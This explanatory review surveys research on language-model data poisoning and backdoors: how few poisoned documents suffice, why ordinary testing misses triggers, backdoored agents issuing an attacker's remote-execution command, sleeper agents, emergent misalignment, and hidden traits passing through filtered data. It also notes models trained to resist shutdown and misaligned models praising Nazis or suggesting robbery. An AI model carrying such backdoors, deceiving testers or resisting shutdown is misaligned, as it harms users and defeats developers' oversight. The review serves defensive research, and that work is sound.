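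The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents and failed at every size with 100. With 250, the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. In most runs, the backdoor appeared after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came between them.

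The number 250 is specific to this experiment. Teaching a model other behaviours, or using other kinds of documents, might take more or fewer, and even for this backdoor the researchers only narrowed the threshold to between 100 and 250. They claim more generally that the number stays roughly constant as models and datasets grow.

The researchers also tested whether this held for behaviors other than producing gibberish. In one test, they trained a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, whatever the share.

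The researchers also tested post-training by poisoning the example answers for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases containing the trigger in which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through the company's public service. These tests make the claim about a constant number more credible because the behaviours are quite different, but they don't show that 250 documents in pretraining would be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

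### Why a count differs from a percentage

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest models and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest, or about one token in 620,000. The same amount of poison therefore worked even when its share of the data was more than 20 times smaller.

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, considered an attacker with about 0.1% of the pretraining data. For documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, 0.1% would be about 7,000 documents for their smallest models and 155,000 for their largest. For Olmo 3, which has 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data, it would be about 3.5 million. Adding clean data would make an attack harder if the attack needed a fixed percentage,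 but not if it needs a fixed number of documents. Souly and colleagues argue that in the latter case more data even helps the attacker, because a larger dataset draws on more sources where an outsider can insert text.

A possible reason is that if a phrase occurs only in the poisoned documents, they remain the model's only evidence during pretraining about what should follow it, however many clean documents are added. Clean text can still slightly weaken what the model learned from the poisoned documents, because training on each clean document also changes the weights. But larger models learn more from each example, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this may offset the dilution. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

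By the same reasoning, a false claim about a familiar subject should be harder to plant. An attacker trying to teach a model that Paris is in Spain would have to compete with all the pages that place it in France, and a larger dataset would probably contain more of those pages.

The percentage also matters when the aim is to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different shares of corrupted tokens and compared each with a clean model of the same design. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed

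$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, $P$ is perplexity on clean text, and $C$ and $a$ are numbers the researchers fitted to their results. Halving the poisoned share would halve the damage if $a$ were 1 and cut it to a quarter if $a$ were 2.

Halder and colleagues proved that, under standard smoothness assumptions, the exponent should be 2. In their training runs, it was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and the stage of training. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which rare examples contain much of the useful information, so the learner can't limit the influence of extreme data without losing some of that information. It is a hypothesis that large language models behave this way for the same reason.

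The comparison with backdoors requires only that the exponent is positive, because the damage then shrinks towards zero as the poisoned share does. A fixed number of bad documents would therefore do less general harm as the dataset grew. A developer who finds that a new model's overall quality is normal has learned very little about whether a few hundred documents have planted a backdoor.

### What the 250-document result leaves out

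Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, so the documents didn't have to get past a crawler or a filter. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this on pages that contained gibberish, the gibberish survived in only 1.2% of them. Souly and colleagues also did no post-training on the models they pretrained from scratch, whereas every commercial assistant goes through it. In the German-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

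In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for models with more than 13 billion weights or for more harmful behaviours. Earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or get round safeguards than backdoors that produce gibberish.

Anthropic also argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers must act first and developers can then inspect the data and the trained model. It adds that the main obstacle for attackers was always getting their material into the training set, rather than producing enough of it. This is reasonable, but Graf and colleagues' later work on comments weakens it somewhat, because attackers can post comments without special access. The argument also assumes that developers will look for poisoned documents and would recognise a few hundred among billions.

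### Whether a larger model is safer

Training on more clean data doesn't seem to protect a model against a backdoor, at least at the sizes Souly and colleagues tested. A larger model could still be safer if post-training removed more of what it learned from the poisoned data.

Graf and colleagues tested this with a preference instead of a backdoor. They pretrained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on data that included a small share of text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Then they took sentences favouring the chosen company, made a copy of each with the two names swapped, and recorded how often the model gave the original the higher probability. A model with no preference would do so about half the time. Finally, they post-trained each model on clean example answers and repeated the test.

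The table gives their results for data in which poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. Each shift is the difference, in percentage points, between the poisoned model and a clean model of the same size.

| Weights | Shift after pretraining | Shift after post-training | Part of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
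| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally in pretraining, and the larger ones then lost more of it. Each pair of companies had only 20 test items, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points probably means little, but the overall decline is large.

Graf and colleagues held the percentage of poison constant and gave larger models more data, at about 40 tokens per weight, so the largest model received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. This could help explain why, when poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens, the shift after pretraining was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. Such a gap would be expected if the amount of poison matters more than its share. The difference in exposure also makes the figures in the table more encouraging, because the largest model kept less of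 the preference despite receiving far more poison.

Work on backdoors suggests the opposite. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study by Bowen and colleagues that concluded larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens and found that a backdoor worked more often in agents built from the larger models, even after clean post-training.

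The most likely reason for the difference is that a preference, such as one for Boeing, affects answers to ordinary questions, while a backdoor affects only answers to prompts that contain its trigger. Post-training includes many examples of how to answer ordinary questions, and these can correct the preference. If none of them contains the trigger, nothing in post-training corrects the model's response to it. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining such rare associations. Larger models might therefore be better both at learning the corrections that post-training supplies and at keeping a backdoor that it doesn't correct.

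Neither team tested this explanation, and their experiments differ in other respects. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of training data for every model size, while Graf and colleagues used more data for larger models. Hu and colleagues counted a test case as a success if the backdoor worked at least once in 32 attempts, which would pick up weak tendencies that an average hides. Their largest model had 4 billion weights, so the trend could change at commercial scale.

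If the explanation is right, size helps a developer least against backdoors, where help is most needed because a tester can't notice a backdoor until the trigger appears. An always-on preference affects ordinary answers, so a tester who asked about aircraft manufacturers would have a fair chance of noticing it anyway.

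## Hidden behaviour that survives later training

A model with a backdoor should behave like a clean one until the trigger appears. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, turn this into two rates that a researcher can measure. Let $x$ be an ordinary input, $x_\delta$ the same input with the trigger added, $\pi$ the model and $a^*$ the behaviour that the attacker wants. Then

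$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta)=a^*]\big],\qquad \mathrm{FTR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x)=a^*]\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one when the model does what the attacker wants and zero when it doesn't, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over inputs. ASR, the attack success rate, is how often the model does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. FTR, the false trigger rate, is how often it does so without the trigger. If an assistant switches to German in 90 of 100 messages that contain the trigger, and in none of the same messages without it, its attack success rate is 90% and its false trigger rate is zero.

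A model with a false trigger rate of zero can still look suspicious, because planting a backdoor can damage it in other ways. When Zhan and colleagues planted one in a coding model with 30 billion weights, the model solved 20 out of 300 software problems, down from 101. A developer who had tested the original model would have known that something was wrong. Researchers therefore measure general ability as well as the two rates.

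### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, and a developer tests the model on 100,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use. Each prompt has a probability of 0.999999 of not containing the trigger. The probability that none of them contains it is

$$(1-0.000001)^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-0.1}\approx 0.905$$

so the developer has about a 90% chance of finishing the tests without setting off the backdoor once. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, they would need about three million random prompts. If the released system then answers a billion prompts, about 1,000 of them will contain the trigger.

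This estimate favours the developer. If the backdoor works only half the time, the chance of missing it in 100,000 tests rises to about 95%. Somebody also has to recognise the bad output, which is easy with gibberish but much harder with a slightly wrong line of code. Running the same 100,000 prompts on the next version of the model adds little, because prompts that lacked the trigger the first time still lack it. An attacker who plans to supply the trigger personally can also choose something that ordinary users never write, in which case random prompts will miss the backdoor however many the developer tries.

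Developers can forecast some failures that are too rare to appear in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad response, even if it didn't produce one in the test. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast bad responses across many more prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

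The method suits failures that some test prompts come close to causing. If a backdoor is well made, prompts without the trigger may not come close to causing the failure, and the forecast would then be falsely reassuring. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes more generally that such forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lack.

Theorists have shown that testing can fail even when the tester chooses inputs cleverly. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and sells customers advice on which digits of their application to change to get approved. The bank checks the program on a sample of past applications and finds it accurate.

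Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company could build the backdoor so that nobody without a secret key could feasibly find even one input on which the altered program and an unaltered one give different outputs. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, the same sort used to show that digital signatures are hard to forge. They also proved that, for some simple types of model, a backdoor can stay hidden from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data.

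These proofs apply to an attacker who controls the training process. Someone who can only post text online has much less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoned data would probably leave traces that an inspector could detect in the model. Their result is therefore more worrying for a developer who adapts another company's model than for one who trains on web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues also studied classifiers, not large language models.

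### Why clean training may leave it in place

If the trigger never occurs in the clean example answers, post-training has no hidden behaviour to correct. Training on rewards has the same problem because the software scores the model's attempts at a task, so the attacker's behaviour never gets a low score if it never appears in an attempt.

Clean training can still affect a backdoor indirectly, because both depend on the same weights. Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of one small training step with an approximation:

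$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\;G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}}$$

Here $L_{\text{bd}}$ is the model's error in predicting the attacker's behaviour when the trigger is present, so a low value means a strong backdoor. The weights are $\theta$ before the step and $\theta'$ after it, and $\eta$ is the step size. $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{cl}}$ are the gradients of $L_{\text{bd}}$ and of the error on the clean examples. The dot means multiplying the two gradients' values for each weight and adding up the results.

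Suppose a toy model has two weights and the clean examples have a gradient of (2, 0), so training on them changes only the first weight. If the backdoor's gradient is (0, 3), the backdoor depends only on the second weight. The dot product of the two gradients is 2 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0, and the clean step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If the backdoor's gradient is (−1, 3), the product is −2, so the step raises the backdoor's error by 2η, where η is the learning rate, and weakens the backdoor slightly. If the product were positive, clean training would strengthen the backdoor, even though nobody intended it to.

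In a real model, with billions of weights, the product is unlikely to be exactly zero. Zhan and colleagues found it to be negative in all three models they tested, so the formula predicts that clean training will weaken the backdoor. The formula also suggests why this weakening might stop early. Once the model handles the clean examples well, their gradient becomes small and the weights barely change, even if the backdoor remains. But the approximation holds only for one small step, and gradients change over thousands of steps, so developers can't use it to predict how much of a backdoor will remain after training.

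### From "sleeper agents" to poisoned pretraining

The best-known early evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and found that they survived later safety training on clean data. The title compares such a model to a spy who lives an ordinary life until a signal arrives.

The experiment started with a model that already had a working backdoor, so it did not show how an attacker could insert one. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* notes that Hubinger and colleagues added the backdoor after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data, and questions whether a real attacker would have access at that stage. Developers usually choose post-training data more carefully than web text.

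*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning* studied poisoning during pretraining, the stage that outsiders can reach most easily. The researchers pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then post-trained them on clean example answers and preferences. Of the four attacks they tried, three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat private text from its context window, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and gave the model a false belief or a preference for a product.

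The attacks designed to cause gibberish, leaks of private text and false beliefs all had a measurable effect after post-training. Some of the finished models answered every test prompt with gibberish when the trigger was present, but their writing was otherwise indistinguishable from a clean model's. The attack designed to make models comply with harmful requests did not survive post-training, an important exception because it most resembled the attacks that had worried people after *Sleeper Agents*.

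### Backdoors in agents

All four of those attacks targeted what a chatbot writes. In October 2026, Hu and colleagues reported a test of whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent do something harmful after clean post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, again poisoning 0.1% of the data, and turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a particular command that would let the attacker run a program on the user's machine.

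Post-training had three stages, all with clean data: roughly 144,000 example answers, about 9,400 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and rewards for completing 200 command-line tasks. After each stage, the researchers gave the agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger, with 32 attempts at each.

In the strongest setting, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences and 92.7% after training on rewards. Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the backdoor, and the first stage made it more usable. Straight after pretraining, the average success rate was only 30.2%, ranging from 1.3% to 85.0% across three training runs that differed only in their random settings. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format of the test requests. A developer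 who tested the model at that point could have seen a much more reassuring result than one who tested the finished agent.

The 92.7% rate is lenient because it counts the attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked. Hu and colleagues justify this by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The agent issued the command in 50.9% of individual attempts, which is the better guide to the risk for a person whose agent meets the trigger once.

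The type of trigger made a large difference. The figures so far are for a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request. Hu and colleagues also tested a trigger made of rare text, which the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The table gives the results for both after the last stage of post-training. The main figures are averages of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

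| Trigger | Weights | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs naturally in a request | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| Occurs naturally in a request | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Occurs naturally in a request | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare text placed by the attacker | 0.6 billion | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
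| Rare text placed by the attacker | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare text placed by the attacker | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

With the rare text, even the largest model issued the command in only 1.8% of attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for only 10.5% of requests. If every attempt had had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of requests would have succeeded at least once, so the successes must have clustered on certain requests. A tester who knew the trigger could still miss the backdoor by trying it in only a handful of requests.

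Average success rose with model size for both triggers, but results varied widely between runs. With the natural trigger and the same amount of poison, the 1.7-billion-weight model succeeded on 24.4% of requests in one run and 83.5% in another. Neither an attacker nor a developer could have predicted which result they would get. Success rates were much lower in other settings Hu and colleagues tried, and in some cases were zero.

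The poisoned agents almost never issued the attacker's command when the trigger was absent. On a standard set of command-line requests, they did so in 0.0% of attempts at every model size and every stage of post-training. On copies of the test tasks with the trigger removed, they did so in at most 0.06% of attempts. Models that Hu and colleagues had pretrained without poison never issued the command, even when the trigger was present, so the behaviour came from the poisoned data.

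Tests of general ability did not reveal the poisoning either. The 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks after pretraining with poison and 58.3% without it. At the end of post-training, the poisoned agents gave exactly the right command for 11.5% of requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean agent. Both of these last scores are low, so Hu and colleagues demonstrated a persistent backdoor in agents much less capable than a commercial coding agent.

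The poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or about half a million documents, far more than the 250 used in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Hu and colleagues then reduced this to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, for the largest model and the rare trigger. The finished agent still issued the command at least once for 1.4% of requests with the trigger, and never on the same tasks without it. This was a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave a lower rate of 0.8%, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. The result suggests that a trace of the backdoor can survive with very little poison, but it is too noisy to show the minimum amount needed.

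### When clean training does weaken a backdoor

In other experiments, later training has made backdoors much less reliable. Zhan and colleagues studied a developer who adapts a supplier's model without knowing that it contains a backdoor. The backdoor initially worked every time in their coding models, which had 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Training on clean example answers cut the success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Further training on rewards barely changed these rates, leaving them at 7%, 20% and 8%.

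Training on clean examples removed most of the backdoor, and further training on the same examples reduced what remained in the 7-billion-weight model without eliminating it. When the researchers placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, reward training doubled the backdoor's success rate in the largest model from 6% to 12%. That increase is only six extra successes in 100 test cases, and the researchers say they can't yet explain it or tell whether it would happen again.

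In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the example answers for models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time when 2% of the relevant examples were poisoned. After the models were trained on clean preferences, its success rate was close to zero at every model size. The researchers also found that poisoning two stages of post-training could succeed where poisoning either stage alone had failed, so they describe the clean training as having deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it.

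Clean preferences almost wiped out this backdoor but made no difference to the one in Hu and colleagues' agents, even though both teams took their preferences from the same public collection. The contents of the collection probably explain the difference. Sanderson and colleagues used its examples of how to respond to harmful requests, and their backdoor made models respond badly to harmful requests. The clean data therefore covered the behaviour that the attacker wanted to change, even though it didn't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues' agents were doing routine computer tasks when the trigger appeared, and training a model to refuse dangerous questions has little bearing on those tasks.

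*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning* fits this explanation too. It used the same collection for safety training, and the backdoor for harmful requests did not survive, while the one that produced gibberish did. The three experiments differ in other ways, including when the poison was added and how much there was, and nobody has tested the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, post-training protects best against hidden behaviour that resembles something the developer already trains against. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't tell whether that protection applies.

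### What remains unshown

Nobody has published a test like Hu and colleagues' on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Hu and colleagues expect such models to be at least as vulnerable, because success rose with size in their tests and did not level off. However, they tested only three sizes, which is limited evidence for extending the trend that far. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the model with 30 billion weights kept less of its backdoor than the one with 7 billion, though the larger model came from a newer family. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks on post-training and found that success depended heavily on the particular model and did not rise steadily with size.

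Commercial models also go through much more post-training than these agents did. Olmo 3 had 45 billion tokens of it, whereas Hu and colleagues' reward stage covered 200 tasks. Many developers also add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives extra weight to high-quality data, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown. More clean training could weaken a backdoor further, but *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that clean reward training can also greatly strengthen a planted behaviour that was almost invisible beforehand. One of the models in which this happened was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model whose backdoor the researchers had planted during post-training.

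It is also unclear how complicated a hidden behaviour can be and still survive from pretraining. Hu and colleagues' backdoor always produced essentially the same command, which a model can memorise. They did not show that the same method could teach an agent to adapt its harmful action to the computer it was working on, or to respond to a combination of circumstances instead of a recognisable piece of text. *Sleeper Agents* involved more varied behaviour, including writing code with security flaws, but Hubinger and colleagues trained it in directly with a great deal of malicious data. A secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests, would need to work in situations the attacker hadn't foreseen. No published experiment has planted anything that flexible through a small share of pretraining data and then found it intact in a finished agent.

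## Behaviour that spreads beyond what the data shows

In most of the attacks described so far, the poisoned data contained examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted, so anyone who found the documents could have worked out what they taught. But a model can also learn behaviour that appears in none of its training examples, and then a developer who reads every document may still be wrong about what the model will do.

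Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well experts can predict such effects. They created sets of about 150 questions and answers. Each set gave a small model trained on it a behaviour that seemed unrelated to the set's content. For example, a model trained on one set of everyday questions unrelated to distress apologised repeatedly when criticised. The team asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the sets and pick which of eight behaviours each would cause. Four failed an attention check and were excluded, and the other 21 were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many sets caused several of the eight behaviours.

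A frontier model was right 86% of the time when predicting what behaviour a training set would cause, but this figure overstates its skill. When it missed the behaviour that a set was built to cause, it usually answered that the trained model would resist being shut down, which 67% of the sets also happened to cause.

The experts' 63% is weak evidence about ordinary data, because Ye and colleagues looked for datasets with surprising effects. The participants also spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each one. However, they knew that every dataset had a side effect and had eight options to choose from, whereas a developer checking real training data doesn't know whether there is a side effect and has no such list.

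### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can lead to broad harmful behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. The best-known example is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who came across the effect by accident. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026).

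Betley and colleagues also ran a control, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes. They kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code was nearly the same in both versions, so the flaws alone can't explain the result. The versions differed in whether the assistant was harming the user or doing as the user asked.

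Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the trained model open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and having another model score the answers from 0 to 100. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The share of misaligned answers varies widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports 27.7% for an open model with 14 billion weights, and *ContextLift* (2026) reports 34% to 38% for models trained on bad security, legal or medical advice.

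Training a model on wrong advice, like training it on flawed code, can cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and found this effect every time. After the car-maintenance training, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

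Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found emergent misalignment in a model that never received bad answers to copy. They trained it only by scoring its own answers, with higher scores for wrong ones. A score carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so they suspect the training draws on something the model has already learned.

### Why narrow training might spread

One explanation is that the training changes which character the model plays. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) sets out the idea that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, and that post-training then settles it into the role of a helpful assistant. Someone who quietly hands over insecure code is more likely to be malicious than to be a competent assistant, so training on such code shifts the model towards malicious characters, who also behave badly on other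 subjects. This would explain the control result, since a teacher who supplies flawed code to a security class isn't malicious.

Some direct evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training, and found a pattern they labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar test on a group of persona patterns that were present before the bad training. Blocking them during that training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

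Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They measured how far each of 822 prompts lay from the bad training data in the original model's internal representation. After training on that data, the models gave the most harmful answers to the prompts closest to it. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reversed the other. When the researchers instead told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

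The format of the data also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Such a large drop suggests that the model had not simply learned "be evil" from the content.

The two accounts seem less opposed than Li and colleagues suggest. The persona work describes what changes inside the model, and the distance work describes which prompts bring the change out. A model could learn a malicious character and adopt it mainly when a prompt resembles the bad data. Developers would still need a way to recognise a harmful dataset among thousands of ordinary ones, because the distance measure only ranks prompts for a dataset already known to be harmful.

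### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Diluting the bad data with good data reduces misaligned answers on standard tests, but they can become common again when prompts resemble the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, and the newer GPT-4.1 to about 2% at most. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the models to answer in a format like that of the coding exercises, the rates rose to 25.0% for GPT-4o and 43.3% for GPT-4.1.

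In conditional misalignment, anything in a prompt that resembles the bad training data can trigger bad behaviour. This is similar to a backdoor, except that nobody has to plan the trigger. Ordinary tests can easily miss both.

Later training on good data can also leave misalignment that standard tests miss. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples removed emergent misalignment completely. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, and their model looked aligned on the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues related to code. Wang and colleagues tested ordinary prompts, so their models may have kept some conditional misalignment that the tests couldn't reveal.

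Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in models trained on the security-course control data, but Dubiński and colleagues found a significant amount in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts included cues from the course material.

*ContextLift* confirms the pattern in other models. Adding general safety examples cut misalignment to between 1.9% and 5.6%, but one sentence related to the subject of the bad advice raised it again, to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. The paper's remedy reduced these rates to 2.6%, 6.1% and 12.8%, but a medical chatbot that gave harmful answers to one question in eight would still be unusable.

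### Old bird names

The data doesn't have to contain anything harmful. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for the name of a bird with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that people no longer use. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues report in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that the model then behaved in general as though it belonged to the 19th century.

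The list of names fits at least two kinds of speaker, a modern person who likes old names for birds and somebody living in 1838. A person reading the list would probably assume the first, and would expect only the model's answers about birds to become slightly odd. But GPT-4.1's answers on other subjects were consistent with somebody living in 1838.

The "inductive backdoors" of the title take this further, because the model arrives at both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither. In an ordinary backdoor, the training data pairs the trigger with the behaviour, so a reader who looked in the right place could find both. Suppose a model learned to answer letters dated in the 1920s, 1930s and 1940s in the style of each decade. With an inductive backdoor, a letter dated 1974 might then get an answer in the style of the 1970s, although a search of the training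 data would find neither that date nor that style.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues, who published their results in *Nature* in 2026, told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the lists, which didn't mention animals. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), students sometimes took on the teacher's preference and even put cat puns in their answers. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a smaller open model.

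The condition was that teacher and student had the same starting point, meaning that both began as copies of one model. A simplified version of the mathematics shows why this helps. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's weights, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student learns to reduce the squared difference, a small training step changes its weights by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The dot product of $\Delta$ and this step shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

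$$\Delta\cdot\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so to this approximation the step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the prompt is about. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also pulls the student towards the weights behind the teacher's love of cats. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the argument no longer holds. Even with the same starting weights, the result gives only the direction of one small step and doesn't show how much of the trait the student will acquire.

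Experiments have mostly found that preferences do not transfer between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animal preferences in both directions between two families of open models and found no transfer. For example, after training on numbers generated by an OLMo model with a preference for cats, a Qwen model named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before.

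But the shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials on small models and compared each student with control students, whose numbers came from a model without the preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students favoured the animal more than any control did, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% of students did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. A few of these students still changed a great deal, by up to 61.1 points.

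To look for the signal in the numbers, Tang and colleagues also made new lists of random numbers that preserved only how often the teacher had used each one. These lists passed on 40% to 92% of the original effect in several versions of one small model, but only 5% to 36% in another model family. A person reading the lists would see nothing odd, but counting how often each number appears might in some cases detect part of the signal.

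### Filtering and "phantom transfer"

Few developers train assistants on lists of random numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden preferences could also pass through ordinary questions and answers, and whether a developer could filter them out. They took data from models that secretly favoured a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and used software to remove every answer that seemed to refer to it. The remaining data looked like 52,000 short, helpful replies.

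Student models from several families picked up the preference in nearly every combination the researchers tried, while those trained on clean data scored close to zero. Ordinary prose may transfer the preference between families more easily than numbers because, as Tang and colleagues point out, it can carry more meaning. The strength of the preference varied widely. When asked for favourites in a further test, one model named Reagan in 96% of answers and another in 6%.

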